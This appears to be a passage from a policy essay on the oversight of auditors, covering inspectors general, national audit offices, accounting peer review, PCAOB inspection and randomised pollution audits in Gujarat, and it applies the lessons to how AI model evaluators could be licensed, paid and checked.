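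Such a letter is only a request. If the recipient refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena. If the recipient defies the subpoena, the House can sue or refer the person for prosecution to the Justice Department, which the President controls. Lawsuits are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

Congress has more direct power over money, appointments and the law. It sets the budgets of inspectors general, and the Senate can reject a President's nominees before they take office. The Congressional Research Service counted three major sets of amendments to the Inspector General Act between 2008 and the start of 2023. Courts have a narrower role. A judge can rule that an auditor exceeded its legal powers and refuse to enforce its subpoena, for example, but will rarely consider whether an audit was done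 well.

Congress is also one of the auditors' main customers, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Legislators who use audit reports should notice when the work is poor, but they may also judge an auditor by whether the findings help their party. Joseph Cuffari, the Trump-appointed inspector general for homeland security, criticised the Biden administration's border policies, and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported allegations that the Integrity Committee was singling him out. Democrats complained about Cuffari, particularly over his office's handling of deleted Secret Service text messages from January 2021. It is hard to tell from this dispute how good his audits were.

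Elected politicians also have little time. According to CREW, the Integrity Committee received 1,508 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and referred 41 for review. At that rate, a congressional committee taking over this work would have to sort about 3,000 complaints a year. It would need to hire experts to do so, and someone would have to oversee those experts.

### How parliaments audit their own auditors

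The United Kingdom gives part of this job to a small group of legislators. The National Audit Office examines government spending for the House of Commons, and the Public Accounts Commission, which Parliament created in 1983, oversees the audit office. The commission has nine members: the Leader of the House, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee and seven other members of Parliament who are not ministers. It reviews the audit office's budget and appoints an outside accounting firm to audit the office's accounts. The firm can also examine whether the office spends its money well.

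The head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, serves a single ten-year term. The Prime Minister proposes a candidate with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, who by convention comes from the opposition, and the Commons then votes. Removing the Comptroller takes a vote of both Houses. Members can suggest subjects for audits, and the Comptroller must consider their suggestions but decides alone what to examine and report. Elected politicians therefore control the auditor's money and appointment but cannot dictate its conclusions.

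This system did not stop John Bourn's spending on foreign travel. Bourn became Comptroller in 1988, when the post had no time limit. In 2007, journalists revealed how much his travel had cost, and he left the following January. The commission, which had reviewed his office's budget every year, then ordered a review of how the office was run. In 2011, Parliament added the ten-year limit and a supervisory board.

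GAO has more say over who checks it. It hires the firm that audits its accounts and invites the foreign teams that review its work. Its head, the Comptroller General, appoints its inspector general and can dismiss that person after giving Congress reasons. But the President appoints the Comptroller General to a 15-year term, with the Senate's consent, from candidates recommended by a commission of congressional leaders.

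That leaves Congress, which usually treats GAO as a source of advice. In February 2026, the House Oversight Committee called the acting Comptroller General, Orice Williams Brown, to testify about duplication in government programmes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026) urged members to use the hearing to ask about GAO itself.

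### A market of licensed AI auditors

For AI, the democratic argument is mostly used against private evaluators, but some supporters of private evaluation share its premise. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) complain of a "democratic deficit" when industry bodies write the rules. One of their examples is an international technical report on bias in AI, which offers statistical measures of unfair treatment. Engineers wrote it, although societies have normally decided what counts as discrimination through legislation and the courts. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate.

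They think governments also lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, so they would divide the work:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company in the field must hire one of them, and can switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
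5. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because a regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract investment in better tests, which they doubt governments would ever develop themselves.

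The non-profit Fathom promotes a voluntary version, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would still set the outcomes and license the verifiers, but companies could choose whether to take part. Those that passed would earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty. California's SB 813 follows a similar model. Fathom also supports the federal FRONTIER Act, which would license competing verifiers and hold both them and the AI companies to a single standard of adequately reducing catastrophic risk.

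Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield (2026) argue that some such institution is urgently needed. They point out that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (July 2026), the policy analyst Keller Scholl attacked the whole idea of a market. Freedman had claimed that independent verifiers could keep facts separate from political choices. Scholl replied that vaccines are safe, but that this has not kept them out of politics.

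Scholl's main objection was that AI verifiers would have an incentive to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these government-approved agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost customers at once, whereas the penalty for leniency was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to offer the minimum that the government accepts, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, but a business buying an AI model may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, because other people would bear much of the harm.

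His criticism applies most strongly to Fathom's version, in which developers can stay out and verifiers cannot fine them. Hadfield and Clark's version depends on whether the government can tell that a regulator is failing. It probably could for self-driving cars, because accidents happen every day. For AI models that might help someone build a biological weapon, there are no comparable accidents to count, and Hadfield and Clark propose a government panel of experts to judge whether each testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is safe. The panel would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

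Governments could assign verifiers at random, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. Scholl thinks this would defeat the purpose, because a verifier that could not win clients would have no reason to improve its tests. This may be too pessimistic, since the government could give next year's work to the verifiers that found the most genuine flaws this year. But officials would again have to recognise good testing.

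Scholl does not say who should do the testing instead. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, also opposes verifiers hired by developers, but it proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on each assessment. Rejecting verifiers hired by developers is therefore not enough to justify testing by the state.

### Testing by the state

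*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for state testing by comparing nine auditing systems in American industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It divides an audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work themselves when the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to verify.

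Frontier AI scores highly on all four counts. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could still check a developer's management and computer security, or test a model from the outside, under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes what governments do and does not measure whether it works. A public body can hold the legal power to approve a product and still depend on the auditee to check it. This has happened in aviation, one of their examples of heavy public involvement. The US aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. It did so with Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of these planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

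The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the closest existing examples for AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. Elected politicians oversee both, but with much less legal structure than national audit offices have.

| | UK National Audit Office | GAO | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
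|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own statute | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who chooses its head | The Commons, after the Prime Minister and the Public Accounts Committee's chair agree | The President, with Senate consent | The technology department | The Commerce Department |
| Who sets its budget | The Commons | Congress | The department, from money Parliament grants | The department, from money Congress grants |
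| Who can audit it | A firm appointed by the Public Accounts Commission | A firm that GAO hires; its inspector general | The National Audit Office | The department's inspector general; GAO |
| Who can change its purpose | Parliament | Congress | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary |

Legislators have asked both institutes' departments some useful questions. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the US standards institute about its plans to fund outside AI safety research. They worried that it had not explained how it would choose recipients, and that much of the field's research was poor. In May 2024, the Commons science committee cited reports that some developers had not let the British institute test models before release, and asked the government to name any that refused.

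These inquiries concerned money and access. Neither legislature appears to have published a review of whether the institutes' tests are technically sound. The National Audit Office could examine the British institute's costs and management now, but it would have to hire specialists to judge a test for deception. Many of the best candidates work for the institute or for the companies it tests.

### Paperwork, pay and politics

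Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that more oversight of this kind would help. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audits had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors often could not judge the work, so they checked the organisation's systems for checking it. Organisations responded by producing records that suited the auditors. Sometimes these records had little to do with the real work, and sometimes people changed the work to make it easier to audit. When an audit failed, the usual response was to demand more auditing, so the checks accumulated without anyone showing that they worked.

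Audits of AI could easily become empty rituals too. Suppose a developer tests its model, an evaluator checks the developer's records, an accreditation body checks the evaluator's procedures, and foreign accreditation bodies check the accreditation body. Only the developer would have tested the model itself. Power relied mainly on British examples and did not measure how often audits became rituals of this kind, so his book is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

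Supporters of state testing can draw on Power's argument, since a government team that runs its own tests would replace several layers of records with direct evidence. But the government would need the staff, and Stein and colleagues estimate, as a first approximation, that a large jurisdiction might require hundreds of people, roughly as many as in nuclear safety. Pay for most career staff in the US government is capped just below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times as much. The British institute has recruited well by paying some specialists more than normal civil service rates. Fathom bases much of its case for private verifiers on its belief that AI is too complex for most government regulators.

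State testers also work for politicians, who can redirect them quickly. In February 2025, British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute that June and criticised the use of safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Voters had recently elected both governments, so anyone who accepts the democratic argument should regard such changes as legitimate in principle, although neither legislature had voted on them.

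Political direction can also make sound results harder to believe. In 2025, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so more often than American models and were less secure. Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may well have been accurate, but the results were what the government wanted, and a favourable report on an American company with friends in the White House would be open to doubt for the same reason. Scholl's remark about vaccines is relevant here too, because government agencies produced or reviewed much of the evidence that vaccines are safe.

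A law modelled on the one that governs the National Audit Office could reduce this problem. The head of a state AI institute would serve a fixed term, choose which models to test and report directly to the legislature. Elected politicians would still set the institute's budget and decide how much risk to accept, but a minister could no longer tell the institute to drop a test.

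## Do peer reviewers and public inspectors catch bad auditors?

Peer review, public inspection and oversight by legislators all depend on someone noticing a bad auditor and acting. The most detailed recent evidence on whether this happens is GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), an audit of CIGIE's Integrity Committee. Four House Republicans requested the audit, including Clay Higgins, who later sponsored the bill to abolish CIGIE. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations.

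### How well the Integrity Committee kept its own rules

GAO used a random sample to judge how the committee handled ordinary cases. It drew 80 of the 458 eligible cases and dropped one that was outside the audit's scope. The remaining 79 gave estimates accurate to within about ten percentage points. GAO also hand-picked five of the 15 investigations to cover different kinds of office and to include both allegations the committee upheld and ones it did not. It warned that findings from those five could not be generalized to all 15.

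| Requirement | What GAO found | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a complaint immediately | About 97% of cases | Random sample |
| Meet every time limit for opening and reviewing a case | About 24% of cases | Random sample |
| Record all the required information about a case | About 92% of cases | Random sample |
| Finish an investigation within 150 days | None of five; they took 427 to 1,246 days | Hand-picked investigations |
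| Update Congress on late investigations | 63 of 73 updates | Hand-picked investigations |
| Get a monthly progress report from the investigators | 53 of 90 reports | Hand-picked investigations |

The 24% figure sounds worse than it is, because a case counted as a failure if even one step was late. In 49% of the cases that missed a limit, the most common lapse, the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel took more than seven business days to decide whether a complaint should go to the committee. Neither is part of the inspector general community, so this delay is weak evidence that inspectors general protect one another. In 46%, the committee's lawyers did not give members a written analysis a week before the meeting, sometimes because a chair had allowed them to brief members orally instead. In 14%, the letter telling the complainant that the case was closed went out late, which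 would not have changed the result.

### Fifteen investigations from 16,245 complaints

Only about one complaint in 1,080 led to a completed investigation. This doesn't prove that the committee is failing, because anyone can fill in its web form, but it handles only complaints about inspectors general, their senior staff and the two heads of the Office of Special Counsel. It can't help someone whose agency has wrongly refused them a benefit.

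The number of investigations has also changed less than the large number of complaints suggests. In the 2014 fiscal year, the committee counted 72 allegations and sent four for investigation. In the period GAO studied, it opened about 102 cases a year and completed just over three investigations a year. If its staff had already screened out hopeless complaints before counting the 72, the share that led to an investigation has fallen only from about 6% to about 3%, and both figures are based on very few investigations.

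The committee's way of sorting complaints is a better reason to worry. One employee, the program manager, decides which complaints are frivolous. The committee's rules require a lawyer to check these decisions, but in January 2021 its chair dropped the check without recording the change. GAO sampled only complaints that had become cases, so its audit could not show how many of the other 15,800 or so deserved attention. If only one in 1,000 did, the committee missed about 16 cases, roughly as many as it investigated.

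The committee has turned away at least one complaint that later proved to have some merit. POGO's *From Sleeping Dogs to Watchdogs* criticised it for declining to investigate a deputy inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security who had allegedly campaigned against her superiors. In October 2024, after a wider inquiry, the committee found that she had abused her authority by resisting her new boss, according to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024).

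### Investigators whom the committee could not direct

The shortest of the five investigations took nearly three times the legal limit, and the longest took almost three and a half years. Committee officials told GAO they had trouble finding inspectors general who would lend investigators and prioritize the work. They also said they could not force those offices to send the monthly progress reports, 37 of which were missing. The inspectors general for defense and agriculture have their own trained investigators for cases against senior officials. GAO described these units for comparison but did not measure whether they work faster. POGO has proposed that the five largest inspector general offices take turns investigating for the committee and be allowed to refuse only if they have a conflict of interest.

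In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions, and not always in the accused official's favour:

- The investigators concluded that one official had not been candid with them. The committee blamed the four years that had passed since the events and did not uphold the allegation.
- The investigators thought another official had more likely than not abused their authority. The committee disagreed and gave no reason.
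- The committee reported as fully proved an allegation that the investigators had considered only partly proved.
- The committee upheld one allegation but did not mention three others that the investigators had examined and found unproved.

The committee can disagree with its investigators, and it may have been right each time it did. But whoever decides on discipline gets both documents and cannot tell why they conflict. The committee's lawyer told GAO that the final reports were clear enough, and that the committee had recently decided to tell investigators not to say whether allegations were proved. That would remove the contradiction without explaining how the committee reached its conclusions.

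### The check that everyone left to someone else

GAO found that none of the five files showed that anyone had checked whether the committee's borrowed investigators were independent and competent. Officials said they had to trust the investigators' own offices and expected peer review to catch any problems, because the next team to review such an office could choose to read the file on the committee's investigation. But the committee had no process for checking the results of those reviews or for making sure that its investigations were among the files reviewers could choose. Each office was supposed to tell the committee if reviewers picked one, but the committee had never received such a notice.

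This does not prove that the offices hid anything. If reviewers read ten of the 200 investigations that a large office has closed, each one has a 5% chance of being picked. With 15 investigations at those odds, there is a 46% chance that reviewers would pick none of them. Offices may also have left the committee's investigations out of the pool, or forgotten to report that reviewers had chosen one. The committee could not tell which of these had happened. If an overseer wrongly believes that another layer is doing a check, it has less reason to do the check itself, so adding the second layer can leave an auditor less closely watched than before.

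CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the lawyer's check on rejected complaints and explaining any disagreement with investigators. GAO still listed all eight as open in June 2026, but it had made them only recently. In a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026), CIGIE's chair, Cheryl Mason, also blamed the committee's design, pointing out that its six members rotate and all have full-time jobs elsewhere. According to POGO, GAO had previously audited the committee's handling of allegations in 2009. POGO wants an audit every two years, which would probably have revealed much earlier that the lawyer had stopped checking.

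### How often an office passes its peer review

Peer reviewers seldom give an inspector general's audit office a bad rating. In *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan and the Role of the Special Inspector General*, Jon Rymer (2010), who was the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and ran CIGIE's audit review programme, told a Senate subcommittee that the "vast majority" of reviews had ended in a "pass". He gave no figure. GAO's *Peer Review Reports* describes the pass that GAO's own inspector general received in 2018 as "the highest available", but because nearly every office passes, the rating does little to show which offices are better.

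A high pass rate is hard to interpret. If 95 of 100 offices pass, the reviewers may have caught all five offices with serious weaknesses, or there may have been ten and the reviewers missed half. The report on an office that passes does not help readers tell which is true, because it lists no deficiencies. Reviewers put lesser criticisms in a separate letter.

### The inspector general for Afghanistan

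Congress created a special inspector general in 2008 to oversee American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan, which had reached $56 billion by early 2011. In March 2009, senators complained that the first inspector general, retired general Arnold Fields, had not hired enough staff. Nine months later, they questioned whether his office could do aggressive, independent work. In February 2010, at least 18 months before the office's first peer reviews were due, Fields asked CIGIE to review the whole office, a request no inspector general had made before.

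CIGIE sent 26 people from seven offices. They rated his audits "pass with deficiencies" and listed five. The first was that nobody in the office regularly checked whether finished audits met the standards. His managers explained that they had been under pressure to produce reports quickly.

Reviewers of investigations use a simpler scale, and they found his office "not in compliance". Richard Moore (2010), the inspector general who led that review, told the same subcommittee that it had ten findings. The most harmful decision was probably to put off hiring investigators until one particular candidate agreed to lead them. The candidate never joined, and the office lost almost a year.

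Moore had to send the rating to the Attorney General, who could suspend the office's law enforcement powers. Fields then gave a former Pentagon inspector general a $95,000 no-bid contract to monitor the office's corrections for two months. Senators suspected that Fields really wanted someone to lobby the Attorney General. In January 2011, Fields removed two senior deputies and, within a week, announced his own resignation. In Government Executive's *Afghan reconstruction watchdog resigns* (2011), an administration official said that he had left voluntarily, while a spokeswoman for Senator Claire McCaskill, who had led the criticism, said she believed the senator had been very influential.

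The office itself improved quickly. Two of the original reviewers went back for three days that January and concluded that its investigations now met the standards, according to CIGIE's *Review of Remediation Relating to the Report on the Qualitative Assessment Review* (2011). They checked only the ten earlier findings, and the next full review was not due until 2013.

Senators had been saying for a year that something was wrong at the office, so peer reviewers did not discover the problem. The reviewers turned a general complaint into ten specific faults that the office could correct and someone else could check. The Justice Department waited for the results of the second visit before deciding on the office's powers, which gave the staff a strong reason to fix those faults. The review would have come much later if Fields had not asked for it.

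### What follows a finding of misconduct

Gail Ennis, the inspector general of the Social Security Administration, also left while overseers were examining her, but her case was more bitterly disputed. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that her office had imposed huge fines on people accused of disability fraud, and the Integrity Committee opened an investigation that year. In a February 2024 letter, Ron Wyden, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, urged President Biden to remove her (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). She received a draft of the Integrity Committee's report in May and announced at the end of the month that she would retire on 29 June.

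Ennis's spokesman denied that the draft had prompted her resignation, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Embattled Social Security watchdog to resign after a tumultuous tenure* (2024). Her reply to the draft, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Who watches the watchdogs?*, gave a different impression. She wrote that the process had "exhausted and disheartened" her, and that CIGIE's leaders were retaliating against her for accusing them of breaking the law. The committee's final report found that she had abused her authority and interfered in an investigation of the fines, according to NewsNation's *Social Security watchdog abused her authority*. The committee's investigation probably made it harder for her to stay, but she left before anyone had to decide whether to discipline her.

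The best-known cases have ended in quite different ways.

| Inspector general | What the overseers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Fields, Afghanistan reconstruction | 2010: investigations below standard, five deficiencies in audits | Resigned in January 2011 |
| Carl Hoecker, SEC | 2020: poor investigation of a matter inside his own office, improper contact with a witness | Suspended, then retired a few months after POGO identified him |
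| Laura Wertheimer, Federal Housing Finance Agency | 2021: abuse of authority, obstruction of the inquiry | Resigned that July |
| Martin Dickman, Railroad Retirement Board | Hostile work environment | President Biden dismissed him in March 2024 |
| Gail Ennis, Social Security Administration | 2024: abuse of authority, interference in an investigation | Retired before the final report |
| Joseph Cuffari, Department of Homeland Security | October 2024: abuse of authority, misleading answers to the Senate | Still in office in March 2026 |

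Five of the six left, but a superior dismissed only one. The six are not a fair sample, because cases that reach the newspapers are more likely to embarrass someone into leaving. Hoecker kept his post despite a recommendation of discipline up to removal, and POGO noted that CIGIE's annual report had described his case without naming him. Dickman's lawyer complained that the committee had reached vague conclusions through an unfair process, so a dismissal does not show whether the finding was right.

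Cuffari's case shows that even a severe finding can have little effect. After investigating for about four years, the committee sent the White House a 187-page report. According to POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds*, the committee concluded that he had spent about $1.4 million of public money on a law firm's "retaliatory investigation" of former employees who had reported concerns about him. It also found that he had not told the Senate during his nomination process that he had left an earlier government job while under investigation. Cuffari called the inquiries baseless harassment and sued the committee, but a court dismissed his case in 2023.

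The committee recommended action "up to and including removal". Biden had about three and a half months left in office and did not remove him, and President Trump kept him on. The committee had also not pursued some of the most serious allegations, including the late disclosure that the Secret Service had deleted text messages from around 6 January 2021. According to Nextgov, the committee reasoned that key witnesses would probably resist, that it was unlikely to learn much more, and that trying would cause further delay. Congress's deadlines may therefore push the committee towards narrower investigations as well as faster ones.

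In a March 2026 dispute with his own department over a classified report on airport security, Cuffari accused it of having "systematically obstructed" his work, and Republican senators took up his complaint, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*. He may still have found a real problem, but the earlier finding that he misled the Senate about himself gives readers a reason to check his evidence before relying on it. They can't do so here because the evidence is secret.

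### Company auditors under review by their rivals

The large accounting firms reviewed one another for about 25 years, and none is known to have failed a review. Deloitte's favourable report on Arthur Andersen became public about a week before Andersen admitted destroying Enron documents. Deloitte had not examined the Enron audit, because the peer review programme dealt separately with audits that were the subject of lawsuits. The rule was meant to keep reviewers' notes from becoming evidence in court, but it also kept reviewers away from the audits most likely to be bad.

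Andersen may still be an unfair test of the whole programme, which also covered many small firms. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost clients after critical ones. Clients seem to have learned something from the reports, or at least believed they had. This does not show that the reviewers were right, and it is weak evidence about the largest firms, since they all passed.

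Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) came closer to testing the accuracy of peer reviews, using records from a company that insured small and regional audit firms against negligence claims. Firms in which reviewers had found more weaknesses were more likely to face such claims, so reviewers could apparently recognise a weak small firm. They also had less to fear from criticising a small firm than large firms had from criticising each other, because a large firm that offended another might be reviewed by it a few years later.

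### Whether public inspection improved audits

Inspectors from the PCAOB, which replaced peer review for the auditors of listed companies, report far more faults than peer reviewers do. They found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. These percentages can't be compared with a pass rate for whole offices, because they count individual audits and inspectors deliberately choose many difficult ones. They do show that public inspectors are willing to criticise large firms year after year.

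Clients may learn less about auditors from PCAOB inspections than they did from peer review. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that clients treated PCAOB reports as useful information about an auditor's quality. The board gives no overall rating and at first keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private, whereas peer reviewers published a verdict on the whole firm.

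Inspections could still improve audits by making auditors more careful. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, tested this with foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, including China, did not let PCAOB inspectors in, so he compared how audits changed there with how they changed in countries that did. If, for example, warnings that a client might go out of business rose from 5% to 8% of audits in countries that admitted inspectors and from 5% to 6% in the others, he would attribute two percentage points of the rise to inspection.

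He found that auditors the inspectors could reach issued more of these warnings and more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups of auditors had not differed measurably before inspections began. But governments that keep out American inspectors may differ from others in ways that later affected audits. The extra warnings may also be defensive, since auditors who fear inspection can protect themselves by warning about companies in no real danger.

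Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether inspections of auditors increased investors' trust in American companies' accounts. When a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figures. Inspections began to cover companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the three economists could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. Share prices responded more strongly to surprising profits once inspections had begun. Investors therefore seem to have trusted the accounts more, but this doesn't show that the accounts were more accurate, since investors had also trusted Enron's.

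### KPMG and the stolen lists

PCAOB inspectors faulted more than half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2014. The next year, KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, who was hoping for a job at the firm, leaked later lists. KPMG staff used the lists to review the working papers for those audits while they could still add to the papers.

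The leaks undid most of the benefit of inspecting a sample. A firm has to do all its audits properly when it doesn't know which ones inspectors will read. But if it does 1,000 audits and knows which 50 will be read, it can repair those 50 and leave the other 950 as they are.

No overseer discovered the scheme. In early 2017, a KPMG partner learned that one of her own audits was on the list and reported it inside the firm. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several of those involved. In 2019, it paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another in which its auditors had cheated on training exams.

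The episode suggests that KPMG took inspections seriously, since people risked their careers to prepare for them. It also shows that public inspectors have the same weakness as peer reviewers when they want to work for the firms they inspect.

### Features that seem to matter

Congress replaced peer review with public inspection in 2002 as part of a much larger set of reforms, and nobody had both kinds of overseer examine the same audits. The evidence therefore does not show that public inspectors are better in general. It is more informative about particular powers and habits, some of which either kind of overseer could have.

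An overseer needs its own right to see the evidence. Lamoreaux's results suggest that auditors become more careful when an inspector can legally inspect them. The Integrity Committee, by contrast, could not get monthly updates from the people investigating on its behalf. Overseers of AI evaluators would start in an even weaker position, because the evidence often belongs to the developer.

It also helps if a bad result automatically goes to someone who can act on it, and if the overseer soon returns to check. The rating of the Afghanistan office went straight to the Attorney General, with ten faults to correct and a second visit to follow, but the report on Cuffari went to a President who could ignore it. If developers agreed in advance, an AI evaluator that failed a review could lose access to unreleased models until a second visit found the faults corrected.

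The choice of files matters as much as the skill of the people reading them. Andersen's reviewers passed over the Enron audit because of a rule, KPMG knew which audits would be inspected and so which to tidy up, and one employee decided which complaints the Integrity Committee would never see. A simple remedy for the last problem would be to have a second person read a random sample of the rejected complaints.

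None of these studies measured the share of bad audits that reviewers catch, which the public would most want to know before relying on them. Inspectors general already measure something similar at airports, where undercover auditors try to carry simulated prohibited items through checkpoints and count how many get past the screeners. CIGIE could test its peer reviewers similarly by mixing a few audit files with known defects in with the real ones.

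## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the price. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test what happens when a factory loses this control, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their study is the strongest evidence on this question because they could compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements of the same pollution.

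Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. But the prices suggest that many auditors skipped the measurements. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them.

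### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, the researchers put a random half of them under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
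3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had apparently made up figures that met the limit but wouldn't attract attention. About 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a factory met the limit in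 about 29% of readings.

The new system reduced that figure to about 5%. Some invention continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges found. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories under the new one. So the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

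The factories responded by polluting 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. It also depended partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped those readings, the effect shrank by between a third and a half.

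The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues expected them to work only in combination. Without repeat readings, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the factory. Without random assignment, auditors could still win contracts through a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the measurements. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped just when the bonus began. But that comparison was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

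Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed amount. Although the factory still pays, the auditor has much less to gain from pleasing it, because doing so can't raise the fee or win repeat work.

### Planting faults for the auditor to find

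Repeat readings are possible only if a second person can measure the same thing. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, considered an auditor who has to work to make observations that nobody else can see. The article's 2010 draft begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check every night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can make one up, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he can report that the cash matches without checking.

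In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not, so he can be sure of his pay only by counting.

The payments have to be large enough to make counting worthwhile. Suppose counting costs Bob $10 of effort, Ann takes money one night in ten, and nothing else ever goes missing. If Bob always reports that the till is correct, he will be right nine nights in ten without counting. To get him to count, Ann has to pay him more than $100 for a correct answer on nights when she took money, and more than about $11 on other nights. If she took money only one night in a hundred, the $100 would rise to $1,000. Rarer tests therefore need larger rewards for passing or larger penalties for failing.

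Many organisations already use such tests. American airport security projects images of bombs onto X-ray screens to see whether the screeners are alert, and GAO has smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. For AI, someone could secretly switch off one of a model's safeguards before giving the model to an evaluator, and pay the evaluator only if it noticed the change.

The scheme fails if anyone tips off the person being tested, as Rahman acknowledged. A developer would normally have to help plant the fault, and a developer that wanted to keep a lenient evaluator in business could warn the evaluator. A state institute could plant faults without the developer's help in a model that anyone can download. This would test the evaluator's skill, but not whether it would report the same fault in the model of a company it needed to please.

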